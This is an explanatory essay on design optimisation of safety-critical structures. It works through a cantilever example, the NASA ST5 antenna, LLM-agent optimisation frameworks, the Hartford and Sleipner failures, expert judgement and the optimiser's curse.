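# Human judgement and responsibility when machines optimise safety-critical designs

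## How an optimisation machine designs, and which choices remain with people

In design optimisation, a computer searches for the best form of a product or structure. An engineer states what the object must do, what limits it must respect and what counts as better. Software then proposes designs, tests each one by calculation and keeps improving them until the gains stop. Engineers use the technique to make aircraft brackets lighter, stiffen car chassis and lay out civil structures.

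Some of these objects, such as aircraft parts, buildings, offshore platforms and surgical tools, are safety-critical, which means their failure can kill or seriously injure people. The person who approves such a design must answer for it, and so needs to know which features came from the search and which came from instructions someone entered before the search began.

An optimisation machine is any software that generates candidate designs, tests them and searches for the best by a stated measure. This includes conventional search programs, and also AI agents (language models that can plan steps and operate other software) when they run such a search. The designer is the person who sets the problem for the machine and chooses among its results.

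### The parts of an optimisation problem

Park and Chung (2026), in *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework*, write the general problem like this:

minimise f(s, x), subject to gᵢ(s, x) ≤ 0, hⱼ(s, x) = 0 and x ∈ X_ad

Here x stands for the design variables, the numbers the machine may change, such as a thickness. The physical state s, such as how far each point moves under load, follows from them. The function f is the objective, the quantity the machine minimises (or, with the sign reversed, maximises). The gᵢ and hⱼ are constraints, the limits a design must meet, and the equalities among them include the laws of physics. X_ad is the search space, the set of designs the machine may search.

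The machine also needs an evaluator to score each candidate, which may be a simulation, a formula or a scoring rule. A search has converged when further rounds no longer change the design or its score by more than a set tolerance. A converged design may still be worse than the best one in the search space, and the problem itself may have been badly stated.

### A steel bar, worked in full

A steel cantilever, a bar fixed to a wall at one end, sticks out one metre and carries 2 kN, roughly the weight of 200 kg, at its free end. The steel begins to deform permanently at its yield stress of 250 MPa, but the designer allows only 150 MPa to leave a margin. The bending moment M is largest at the wall, where it is 2 kN × 1 m = 2 kN·m. In a rectangular section of width b and depth h, the largest stress is 6M/(bh²), so the 150 MPa limit requires bh² to be at least 80,000 mm³.

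A designer who chooses a square section has nothing left to decide, because the sides must then measure 43.1 mm. The cross-section is 1,857 mm² and the bar weighs 14.6 kg.

A machine can instead choose width and depth separately. The objective is the smallest cross-section, the constraint is the 150 MPa limit, the evaluator is the bending formula, and the search space is any depth, and any width of 10 mm or more. With bh² held at 80,000, the area bh equals 80,000/h, so a deeper bar is always lighter. The machine therefore converges on the narrowest bar allowed, 10 mm wide and 89.4 mm deep. Its cross-section is 894 mm² and its mass is 7.0 kg, 52% less than that of the square bar at the same stress.

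The optimised bar is also stiffer. In ordinary steel, its tip sinks 5.6 mm, compared with 11.6 mm for the square bar. If the designer cares about sag as well as weight, no single bar is best. A bar of 10 by 100 mm has an area of 1,000 mm² and sinks 4.0 mm, while one of 10 by 120 mm has an area of 1,200 mm² and sinks 2.3 mm. Deeper bars sag less but weigh more. These three bars, along with those of depths in between and beyond, form what engineers call the Pareto front, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. The square bar is far from this front because it is heavier and sags more than all three, so no one would choose it on these two measures.

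Then something pushes the bar sideways with 0.5 kN, a quarter of the main load. In the square bar this adds 37.5 MPa at the worst corner, for a total of about 188 MPa, which is over the designer's limit but below yield. In the optimised bar it adds 335 MPa, for a total of about 485 MPa, nearly twice the yield stress. A real bar would bend permanently well before reaching that stress.

The search itself worked correctly. Given both loads, the machine returns a bar of about 21.5 by 86.2 mm, which stays within 150 MPa. This bar happens to have the same area as the original square bar, 1,857 mm². A square bar sized for both loads would need 46.4 mm sides, giving an area of 2,154 mm², so optimisation still saves 14% of the steel. Most of the original 52% saving came from removing steel that would have resisted a load nobody had listed.

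These calculations all leave out the bar's own weight. More seriously, they omit buckling, in which a deep, thin bar can suddenly twist sideways and fail before its material reaches its limit.

### From dimensions to shapes

Choosing b and h is an example of parametric design. *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (Douglas, Howard and Lacey, 2021) describes this as varying physically meaningful parameters within ranges that an expert has set. A person can understand the result, because 10 is a width and 89.4 is a depth. In the wider class that the paper calls generative design, the numbers in the software may have no physical meaning (they may be the weights of a neural network that draws the shape), and the machine searches a much larger space that people find hard to picture.

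Topology optimisation is the workhorse of structural design by machine. It starts from a block of space instead of a list of dimensions. Software cuts the block into small elements, sometimes millions of them, and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The usual aim is the stiffest structure that a given amount of material can make. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, state it in the standard form:

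minimise C = fᵀu, where Ku = f, with the average density of the designable elements no greater than v*

In this formula, f is the list of applied forces (no longer the objective function), u is the list of displacements they cause, and K is the stiffness matrix, which depends on where the material is. C is the compliance, the product of the forces and displacements, and a low value means a stiff structure. For the bar above, which has a single vertical load, C is the force times the sag, about 23 joules for the square section and 11 for the optimised one. The limit v* is the largest share of the space that material may fill.

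Each round of the search solves Ku = f, calculates how much C would change if each element gained or lost a little material, and moves material to where it most improves C. Yang and Wang's program stops when C has varied by no more than one part in ten thousand over the last ten rounds and almost no element is still changing. They call this a test of stagnation and do not claim that it proves an optimum. The formula also has no stress limit, so a very stiff design may still be overstressed at some corner unless someone adds one.

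The machine also has settings that seem minor but affect the result. Without a filter, the method can produce chequerboards of solid and empty elements, which no workshop could make. A filter that averages each element with its neighbours suppresses these patterns, but someone has to choose its radius. Park and Chung reproduce a comparison in which the same problem, run with two radii and three values of a related setting, took from 162 to 312 rounds and ended in different shapes.

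### Evolutionary search, and an antenna that flew

Topology optimisation needs to know which way is downhill. Evolutionary algorithms do without that information, which makes them useful where the evaluator is a black box. Douglas and colleagues set out five stages:

1. Initialisation creates a population of random candidates, each a string of numbers that encodes a design.
2. Evaluation scores every candidate with a fitness function.
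3. Selection picks parents, mostly high scorers, with a few chosen at random to keep some variety.
4. Variation makes new candidates by merging the strings of two parents or by altering numbers at random.
5. Replacement puts the newcomers in place of some or all of the old population, and the cycle returns to evaluation until a candidate scores well enough or the rounds run out.

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, three small satellites launched on 22 March 2006, carried an antenna designed this way. Nobody's life depended on the antenna, but it is a useful example because its makers recorded the work closely and the requirements changed halfway through.

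Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who built the system, first chose a wire antenna with four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The algorithm evolved one arm from instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", and the software copied it three times. The fitness score was the product of three penalties, and a lower score was better. The penalties were for electrical mismatch at the feed, error in signal strength across the required angles, and the number of directions in which the signal fell below the minimum.

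While the resulting antenna was in flight-qualification testing, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work straight overhead, where a symmetrical four-armed antenna has a dead spot, so more searching among four-armed designs could not have solved the problem. The team changed the search space to a single arm, ruled out branching wires because they had proved hard to make precisely, and replaced the third penalty with one that favoured even coverage, since the satellite spins about 40 times a minute. NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the changes as minimal and mostly confined to the fitness functions, and new prototypes were ready within a month. The team also allowed for imperfect workmanship. According to a note on *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, by Hornby,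 Lohn and Linden, the software applied random manufacturing errors to candidates and counted the worse score.

On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a conventionally designed pair. The team estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, against about five for the conventional one. However, the algorithm could not have detected that the orbit had changed.

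### What AI agents add

Until recently, a person had to define the problem before optimisation could start. Peckham, Hicks and Goudswaard (2024), in *Are generative design tools creative?*, reviewed 15 design tools, from brainstorming aids to commercial optimisation packages, and found none that analysed or evaluated the problem definition. Agents now read a request in ordinary language, write the mathematical model, write or call the solver, examine the results, and revise the problem or the code after a failure.

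Park and Chung divide the work among several language models. One turns the request into an objective, constraints and supports, and another checks that formulation. Others plan and write the program and repair it when it crashes. The Critic inspects a picture of the finished design and can send the job back to any earlier stage. They tested the system on minimising the peak stress in an L-shaped beam, a problem with few published examples to copy. It succeeded in 8 of 10 sessions, while a single language model working in one pass, without retries, succeeded in 1. Ten sessions is a small sample, and the system needed between 2 and 12 retries, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of retrying.

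In one of their cases, the user asked for a limit on volume, but the agents wrote a limit on stress. The program ran without error and converged. The Critic caught the mistake only because it compared the result with the original request.

Other systems restrict the agent more tightly. *Agent4FreeFem* (Cui, Gong and Zhu, 2026) makes the model label every value in the problem as "extracted", if it comes from the user's description, or "designed", if the model supplied it to fill a gap, with a reason attached. No later stage may alter an extracted value, and if the software cannot repair a case within a set number of attempts, the case goes to a person. In *TO-Master* (2026), the agent builds the model, but the optimisation starts only after the user confirms the supports and loads. The method is also being used for larger designs. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*,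 Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used an agent to design a floating wind platform.

Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, hold that such systems still depend on objectives, physical models and validation procedures that people supply. A sound result does need people to supply these, but people don't always make every choice themselves. When a request leaves out a number, Park and Chung's system fills it in from standard practice and continues, so the designer may never have considered that number.

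### The choices that people make, or let pass

A person determined the bar's width of 10 mm by setting that as the lower bound on the search space, and the algebra then gave the depth of 89.4 mm. If the designer had entered 5 mm instead, the machine would have returned a bar of 5 by 126.5 mm with an area of 632 mm². With no minimum, it would have kept making the bar thinner, towards a width of zero. The lower bound was therefore the most consequential line in the problem, though it probably felt like a formality. The antenna team made the same kind of choice when it specified four arms.

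People also choose the objective. A bar designed for least weight differs from one designed for least sag, and a buyer who must pay for machining might want neither. When one objective combines two aims, someone must decide how much of one to give up for the other. Cui and colleagues add the volume of material, multiplied by a weight ℓ, to the measure of performance. A higher ℓ leads to designs that use less material but perform less well.

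People then choose the load cases (the sets of forces that the design must survive) and the constraints. The sideways push is one such force, and it is easy to forget because nothing in the output shows that it is missing. The software may also limit the choice, as Yang and Wang's system does by accepting only one load case per problem. They also point out that an agent may add a sensible-looking solid pad that nobody requested, which changes how much material the whole design may use.

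People also choose the evaluator. The bending formula doesn't account for buckling, so a machine that relies on it will never penalise a thin bar for the risk that it buckles. Better simulations reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Douglas and colleagues use the term "reality gap" for the difference between how a design performs in simulation and how it performs when built. An intensive search tends to find designs that score well because of errors in the evaluator.

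Finally, a person selects a design. The designs on a Pareto front trade one goal against another, such as weight against sag, and the best balance depends on what the bar is for. Cui and colleagues' software ran 64 combinations of settings for each of its 32 main test problems. A person who takes the top result from such a list is choosing to accept the machine's ranking as the right one.

### Verification and validation

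Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a design or tool meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its real use. The optimised bar passes verification because its stress under 2 kN is exactly the permitted 150 MPa. It fails validation once someone notices that things will push it from the side. The fault is in the formalisation, the written, checkable version of the requirement that the machine worked to, so checking the bar against that document cannot reveal the fault.

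Tests in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that the final antenna design met the mission's written requirements. An earlier four-armed design had also met the written requirements, but then the orbit changed and those requirements no longer described what the antenna had to do.

Yang and Wang tested an AI agent on 50 short design briefs they had written. Forty were complete, seven lacked a fact that the agent needed to ask for, and three described impossible problems that it should refuse. With text alone, the agent produced the right specification or the right refusal in 37 cases. With tools to build and inspect the geometry, it did so in 44. The tools eliminated the crude failures that would have alerted a user, but the agent also delivered more wrong specifications as finished. These passed all of the software's automatic rules, which test such things as whether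 the supports hold the body still and whether any load is present.

The two researchers decided for themselves which answers were right, and their verdicts agreed on 33 of the 41 disputed outputs, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution. The pattern is harder to dismiss, because a rule that checks whether a problem is solvable contains no information about what the engineer meant. When Yang and Wang let the agent ask questions, its remaining errors disappeared. But a script containing the full intended specification answered those questions, and an engineer who has not thought of the sideways load cannot supply it when asked.

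## What engineering judgement adds to calculation

A calculation settles a question once someone has fixed the inputs and the method. Two competent people who calculate the stress in the same bar, under the same load and with the same formula, will get the same number unless one makes a mistake. Engineering judgement is a reasoned decision on a question that the available calculations leave open, such as whether anything will ever push the bar sideways. It relies on knowledge of how similar things behave and fail.

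Judgement differs from intuition and preference. An experienced engineer may sense that a beam is too thin before finding a reason. That intuition can prompt a judgement, but nobody else can examine it until the engineer gives reasons. Unlike a preference, such as a liking for slender shapes, a judgement needs reasons and can be proved wrong by events. The person who made it should be able to say what would have changed their mind.

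### What engineers have to judge

Someone must define the problem before a machine can search for an answer. A concrete offshore platform, for example, has to float to its site before it stands on the seabed. Thicker walls make it stronger but may stop it floating, so an engineer who treats wall thickness only as a matter of strength will give the machine the wrong problem.

Engineers then decide which loads and which kinds of failure to consider, and no list of these is ever complete.

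Engineers also decide whether a model is good enough for the decision that depends on it. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Methods in Geotechnical Engineering* (1995) describes projects where no prediction is accurate enough, because suitable models don't exist or because the consequences of failure would be too serious. Its example is the Cheakamus Dam in British Columbia, where Karl Terzaghi, a founder of soil mechanics, had trenches cut to deal with layers that might leak.

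Engineers also have to weigh safety against cost, which calculation alone cannot settle. Building codes set a minimum factor of safety, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it is expected to carry. Engineers must still decide whether an arena that holds thousands of people needs a larger factor than a warehouse. They can calculate an answer if they have a probability of collapse and a price for a life, but choosing those two numbers takes judgement.

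### The argument from incomplete formalisation

The case that optimisation cannot do without judgement has four premises:

1. An optimisation machine optimises a formalisation.
2. The requirement exceeds the formalisation.
3. Someone must decide whether the difference matters.
4. The same optimisation cannot make that decision.

If all four hold, a decision must come from outside the optimisation before anyone can properly release the design.

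Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, supplied a precise way to put this in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement R states what people want to be true in the world. Domain knowledge K states what is true there whatever anyone builds. A specification S states what the new system must do. The specification is adequate when

K, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement follows from the domain knowledge and the specification together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

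For the steel cantilever, R is that the bar never bends permanently, S gives the bar's dimensions, and K includes the claim that the only load is 2 kN straight down. R follows from K and S, but K was false, and the machine varied only S.

The first premise is almost true by definition. AI agents complicate it slightly, because a language model can compare a finished design with the wording of the original request. But the search that produced the design still ran on a written problem, and an agent that rewrites the problem starts a new search on the rewritten version.

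The second premise has exceptions. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, lists the ways a formalisation falls short of a requirement: the regulation is ambiguous, the writer omits an unstated convention (such as the load level at which a limit applies), someone copies a threshold wrongly, or the scope is too narrow. Tan also notes that the gap may vanish when the requirement is itself a formal document, such as a data schema. By contrast, a requirement that a structure should not kill anyone covers circumstances that nobody has listed, and competent experts may disagree about whether a given design meets it.

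The third premise is the easiest to dispute, since engineers size thousands of ordinary beams from a building code without considering what the code leaves out. They can do so because a committee already considered those omissions and added a margin. But the designer still has to decide that a particular beam is ordinary enough for the code to apply. If nobody decides, releasing the design has the same effect as deciding that what the code leaves out is harmless.

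The formula makes the fourth premise hard to deny. A machine that searches over S with K held fixed gives no sign that K is false, and it may give its best score to the design that depends most on the error in K, as happened with the bar. Adding the missing load corrects that omission, but the enlarged problem is still a formalisation and may omit something else.

However, the premise is only about the same optimisation, so a second machine with other information might still be able to make the decision. Tan goes further, arguing that no computation can decide whether a formalisation of requirements written in ordinary language is faithful, so an authorised person must decide whether to accept it. This is right if "decide" means "prove", but people cannot prove it either. The argument therefore shows that something outside the search has to judge, but not that only a person could do so or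 that a person would judge well.

### The Hartford roof

Two well-documented failures show what such judgements involve. In both, people did the searching and the computer served as the evaluator.

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars. It measured 91 by 110 metres and rested on four pylons, 25 metres above the arena floor. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) recounts that the engineers chose an unusual design to save money and relied on state-of-the-art computer analysis to confirm that it was safe. The roof collapsed under snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

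The top layer contained bars 9.14 metres long that were under compression. A slender bar in compression can buckle by bowing sideways. Euler's formula gives the load at which this happens:

P = π²EI/L²

E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the distance between the points that hold the bar in line. The design assumed a brace at the middle of each top bar, so that L would be 4.57 metres. Along the edges of the roof, though, the members that met the bar at its midpoint restrained it in only one direction. In the other direction the bar was unbraced over its full length, which doubled L and cut the buckling load to a quarter. This calculation takes a minute once someone has asked which way the brace acts. The bars also had cross-shaped sections, which gave them a much lower I than a tube or an I-beam made from the same amount of steel.

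The computer model could not have revealed the problem because it included only the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals, and it applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. In the actual roof, some posts stood on the midpoints of bars and bent them. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, concluded that a model with the intermediate bracing and the midpoint loads would have shown the designer both the instability and the bending. The firm found that the load on the outer top bars exceeded their capacity by 852% on the east and west faces and by 213% on the north and south. The roof fell under about half the load it should have carried.

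There were plenty of warning signs during construction. A photograph from the time shows two top bars visibly bowed. Inspectors reported excessive sag while the frame was still on the ground. After jacks raised it, the measured sag was twice the calculated figure, and the engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that the panels around the edge would not fit. The project manager told him to deal with it or be held responsible for the delay.

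A rough check would have shown that the engineers' reply was wrong. In an elastic structure, sag is proportional to load and inversely proportional to stiffness. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot, 28% more than the engineers' estimate of 18. The extra weight could explain a sag 28% above the prediction, but the actual sag was twice the prediction. The real frame must also have been about a third less stiff than the computer model.

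The design engineers disputed the firm's findings, and a consultant working for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard. A second investigating firm, Loomis and Loomis, agreed that gross design errors had doomed the roof from the day it was finished, but held that the bars had first failed by twisting. The parties settled out of court, so no court ruled on the dispute. In both firms' accounts, bars buckled even though the computer analysis had led the engineers to trust them.

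### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform with a concrete base 110 metres high, made of 24 cells. Small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top, so the sea filled them and their walls had to hold back its full pressure. On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to fit the deck. When the base was about five metres short of the planned depth, a tricell wall gave way. The 22 people on board escaped, and the structure sank within 18 minutes, a loss of about $700 million.

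The design firm hired two University of Toronto professors to study the failure. Their account, *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000), reports that the engineers had underestimated the force on the wall and overestimated its strength.

The force was shear, which tends to slice through a wall near its supports. The designers calculated it by finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks, as topology optimisation does. Published figures for the shortfall are 43% in Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), 45% in NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) and 47% in a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

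A hand calculation gives this force exactly. Water presses evenly on the wall and the two ends share the push equally, so the shear at each end is

V = pL/2

where p is the pressure and L the span. In the simplified geometry that NAFEMS, an engineering simulation body, uses for teaching, the span is 5 metres. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water, which exerts roughly 0.65 MPa, so each end carried some 1.6 MN for every metre of height, about the weight of 165 tonnes. An analysis that is 45% too low gives 0.9 MN.

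The error came from the mesh, the pattern of blocks. The engineers had to use large blocks because they modelled the whole platform at once, and the blocks in the tricell walls were skewed. The software calculates stress at points inside each block, and these values can be badly wrong when the block is skewed. When NAFEMS tried a similar mesh, the shear was 48% off the true value at the point of calculation and 62% off at the end of the wall.

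The second error was in the building code. Its formula overestimated how much compression strengthens concrete against shear, and predicted that the wall would hold until the water was 120 metres deep. With a safety factor of 1.5, the wall needed to hold to 105 metres.

These figures cast doubt on the lesson usually drawn from Sleipner, which NAFEMS shares, that hand calculation would have been sufficient. An engineer who put the right shear force into the code's formula would apparently still have passed the wall, because 120 metres exceeds 105. One who knew the wall's true strength but used a shear force 45% too low would apparently have passed it too, because failure would have seemed to need 65/0.55, or about 118 metres. On this rough arithmetic, either error alone was enough to hide the danger. The half-the-load sum would have exposed the faulty analysis, which should have made the engineers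 doubt the rest of the design. But to save the platform, someone also had to doubt the code or add steel as a precaution. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall would have withstood another 20 metres of water if the stirrups, the bars that tie its two faces together, had continued further up.

The designers had warnings. An earlier platform, Statfjord A, had cracked at the corners of its tricells in the 1970s. In October 1988 the firm detailing the reinforcement flagged the skewed blocks, and the outside verifier also expressed concern about irregular ones. Two consultants then reviewed every instance. They had some corrected but left those in the tricells, whose angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, within the 45 degrees that a standard handbook allowed. Someone also proposed a minimum amount of steel at every level. The team rejected this because it would add cost and weight, space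 in the walls was tight, and they trusted the analysis.

Wackers concludes from this history that there was "no error". The engineers broke no rule, each choice was reasonable when they made it, and the mistakes became visible only after the sinking drew attention to the tricells. His point about hindsight is persuasive. The software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because the shear was underestimated, the tricell walls were not on that list. But "no error" is too strong. The reviewers asked whether the blocks were within the handbook's limit, when they could have asked whether the resulting force was right, which was easy to answer even in 1988.

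After the loss, the owners needed a new base quickly and could not wait for corrected software. Engineers designed the replacement by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era, and the builders joined it to its deck in April 1993.

### How good expert judgement is

Experienced engineers judged badly at Hartford and on Sleipner. This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on judgement to catch what calculation misses.

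Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke tested the judgement of geotechnical experts in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976). Engineers were going to pile fill onto an embankment on soft clay until the ground beneath it failed. Seven experts predicted the height at which this would happen, and each gave a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. If the experts had been well calibrated and had erred independently, the chance of seven misses would have been one in 128. Their errors probably were not independent, because they all worked from similar data and theory, and the test covered only one embankment. But the misses still matter, because judging a model requires engineers to know how wrong their own estimates may be.

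Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other experts used it successfully. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had prolonged practice with prompt and clear feedback. A person's confidence does not indicate whether these conditions hold.

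Structural engineering meets the first condition fairly well, since steel and concrete behave predictably. It often fails the second, because collapses are rare and a flawed design may stand for years before a load exposes the flaw. The Hartford roof stood for five years. Norwegian Contractors, which designed Sleipner A, had built eleven similar platforms without losing one, but its engineers could learn little from that record about how close the twelfth would be to failure. Some feedback comes sooner. An engineer who predicts how far a frame will sag and then measures it learns something within days, provided that he or she treats a large error as information.

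Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions matter less when an engineer gives reasons. Anyone can check the claim that each end of a wall carries half the load, regardless of the track record of the person who makes it. The objection applies fully to the parts of judgement that are hard to check in this way, such as the sense that a list of loads is complete.

Researchers can also measure judgement before they rely on it. In the Netherlands, engineers often feel that the legally prescribed models overstate the chance that a dike will fail. In *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok had experts estimate failure probabilities and compared the estimates with the models' results. They used Cooke's method, which tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

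### Whether machines could exercise the same judgement

In the blog essay *When AI Designs Without Consequence*, Eltaher argues that AI's limits in design are structural and that more data or larger models will not remove them, because a machine does not own the problem and suffers nothing when it errs. This argument conflates whether a machine can answer for a design with whether it has the skill to assess one. Noticing that a brace acts in only one direction takes skill, and a machine would not need a stake in the outcome to do it.

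The evidence on skill is mixed. Park and Chung's Critic caught a constraint that did not match the request, while Yang and Wang's agent, given better tools, delivered more wrong specifications as finished work. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that a machine could become skilled, since it can practise on far more designs than any engineer sees in a lifetime and get an answer after each. They also suggest a limit, because a machine that gets its answers from a simulation learns what the simulation rewards. For example, practice on Sleipner's mesh would have taught it that thin tricell walls were safe.

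A convincing test would give a machine complete design files, some sound and some with a missing load, a bad mesh or a formula used outside its range, without identifying the flawed ones. It would count false alarms as well as detected flaws. The cases would have to be new, because Hartford and Sleipner are textbook examples and a language model's training data very likely includes accounts of them. Where possible, the correct answers would come from physical tests, as with the embankment, and human experts would judge the same files.

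The test would also have to be large. Tan gives the arithmetic for a simple case, in which a checker with fixed rules accepts k independent designs and every one turns out to be sound. To conclude with 95% confidence that no more than a share α of its acceptances are wrong, one needs

k ≈ ln(1/0.05)/α

This comes to 299 designs for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The result holds only for designs of the same kind as those tested, and Tan does not extend it to one-off decisions, which do not come from a recurring population. A roof like Hartford's is close to one-off, so a machine's or an engineer's good score on other structures would be weak evidence about it.

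## Why an optimised design needs harder checking

Suppose an engineer analyses one bracket with a model that is typically within 5% of the truth. The result is a fair guide to the bracket's strength. If a machine analyses 1,000 brackets with the same model and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is a much poorer guide, because the search has probably picked a bracket whose strength the model overestimates. It has probably also removed material that would have made up for the error.

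### The best score is usually too high

Anyone who uses imperfect estimates to pick the best of many options should expect the chosen one to turn out somewhat worse than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average.

The simplest case has n candidates that all have the same true strength μ. The evaluator gives candidate i the score

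Vᵢ = μ + σzᵢ

where σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's error and each zᵢ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The machine keeps the highest score, so the expected excess over the true strength is σmₙ, where mₙ is the average size of the largest of n draws.

To see why mₙ grows, write Φ(z) for the chance that one draw falls below z. The chance that all n draws do so is Φ(z)ⁿ. A single candidate has only a 0.13% chance of a score more than three standard deviations too high, but among 1,000 candidates the chance of at least one such score is 74%. Averaging the largest draw over its whole distribution gives these values:

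| Candidates tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Excess if σ is 5% of the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2% |

A safety factor of 1.67, as in the steel cantilever, shrinks to about 1.44 if the winner's strength is 16% too high on paper.

Real candidates differ in merit, which weakens the effect. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with evenly spaced true values. The expected excess is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighbours are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a faulty simulation, so the effect fades more slowly than first reported. A search close to converging compares designs of almost equal merit, where the effect is strongest.

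However, such designs resemble one another, so the evaluator tends to make similar errors on all of them. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected excess falls to σ√(1 − ρ)mₙ. With a correlation of 0.9, the 16.2% in the table becomes 5.1%. With a correlation of 1, the evaluator ranks the candidates perfectly and selection adds no bias. But the shared error remains in every score, so comparing candidates cannot reveal it. The cantilever's bending formula had such an error because it left out buckling for every thin bar.

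Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the scores by Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand. In the simple normal case, the adjusted score is

m + (V − m)τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where m is the average true strength of the candidates and τ is the spread of their true strengths. If the true strengths vary as much as the errors do, this removes half of a candidate's lead over the average. The engineer has to estimate both spreads, and the formula does nothing about an error that all the scores share.

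Another remedy is to retest the chosen design with a method whose errors are independent of the first method's. The search did not use the new score, so selection has not biased it. But if the engineer retests three equally strong finalists and keeps the one with the highest new score, that score will again be too high, on average by 0.85 times the standard deviation of the new method's errors.

### Strength that nobody asked for

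A minimum-weight design usually sits exactly on at least one of its limits. If it had strength to spare everywhere, the machine could remove a little more material and still satisfy every constraint.

For example, a frame might have four steel bars of equal length, all in tension, that carry 100, 70, 50 and 30 kN. As in the cantilever, the steel has a permitted stress of 150 MPa and a yield stress of 250 MPa. A designer who wants a single size of bar gives all four the section that the most heavily loaded one needs. A machine that minimises weight gives each bar only the section its own load needs, and uses 37.5% less steel.

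Then a load that nobody listed adds 20 kN to every bar. In the one-size frame, the most heavily loaded bar reaches 180 MPa and the other three stay within the permitted stress. In the optimised frame, all four bars exceed the permitted stress. The lightest bar, which now carries 50 kN on a section sized for 30 kN, reaches 250 MPa and is about to yield.

The designer who ordered only one size of bar did not plan for the extra load, and the spare strength that resulted was not required. Much of the strength in conventional structures arises this way, because designers round up to the next available size or repeat the heaviest detail throughout. Both frames have the same nominal safety factor, but the optimised frame has no reserve beyond it.

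A structure with many parts at their limits also has more places where a failure can start. Suppose each part at its limit has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, and any one failure brings the structure down. A structure with one such part has a 0.1% chance of collapse, while one with 100 has a 9.5% chance.

### Failure modes that coincide

Optimisation can also make a structure more sensitive to small defects by bringing two kinds of buckling to the same load.

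A thin-walled square tube under compression can buckle by bowing sideways as a whole (overall buckling) or by wrinkling in its flat walls (local buckling). If a designer doubles the tube's width without adding metal, the walls become half as thick. The overall buckling load rises fourfold, because the metal is now further from the centre line. The local buckling load falls to one-sixteenth, because it depends on the square of the ratio of thickness to width. The tube fails at the lower of the two loads, so the best width on paper is the one at which they are equal.

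That calculation assumes a perfectly straight tube with perfectly flat walls. A real tube has a slight bow, which puts more compression on one side. The wall on that side wrinkles early and loses stiffness, so the bow grows and compresses the wall further.

Arnold van der Neut analysed this interaction in *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (1969). *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling* (Shen and Wadee, 2017) describes his model column, which had two load-bearing flanges joined by rigid webs that carried no load along the column. Imperfections reduced its strength most when the two buckling loads were nearly equal, and the column could then fail explosively. Waviness in the flanges caused most of the loss.

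Another Dutch engineer, Warner Koiter, had worked out the general theory in his 1945 doctoral thesis, later published in English as *The Stability of Elastic Equilibrium* (Koiter, 1970). He showed that a structure's behaviour depends on whether it is stable at the moment it buckles. A flat plate supported along its edges is stable and can carry more load after buckling, but a thin cylinder under end compression is unstable, and tiny departures from its ideal shape can greatly reduce the load it bears.

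Hutchinson and Koiter, in *Postbuckling Theory*, give the law for a structure with a single unstable buckling mode. Let P_c be the buckling load of the perfect structure, P_s that of the real one, and δ the size of the imperfection that has the same shape as the buckling mode. For small imperfections,

1 − P_s/P_c ≈ (αδ)^½ or 1 − P_s/P_c ≈ (αδ)^⅔

where α is a constant that depends on the structure. The power of ½ applies when the structure is weaker if it buckles to one side than to the other, and the power of ⅔ when both directions are equally weak. If αδ is 0.01, the structure loses 10% of its strength under the first law and 4.6% under the second. Because these powers are less than 1, the first small imperfections do the most damage. Halving the imperfection reduces the loss by only 29% or 37%, so better workmanship recovers less strength than one might expect.

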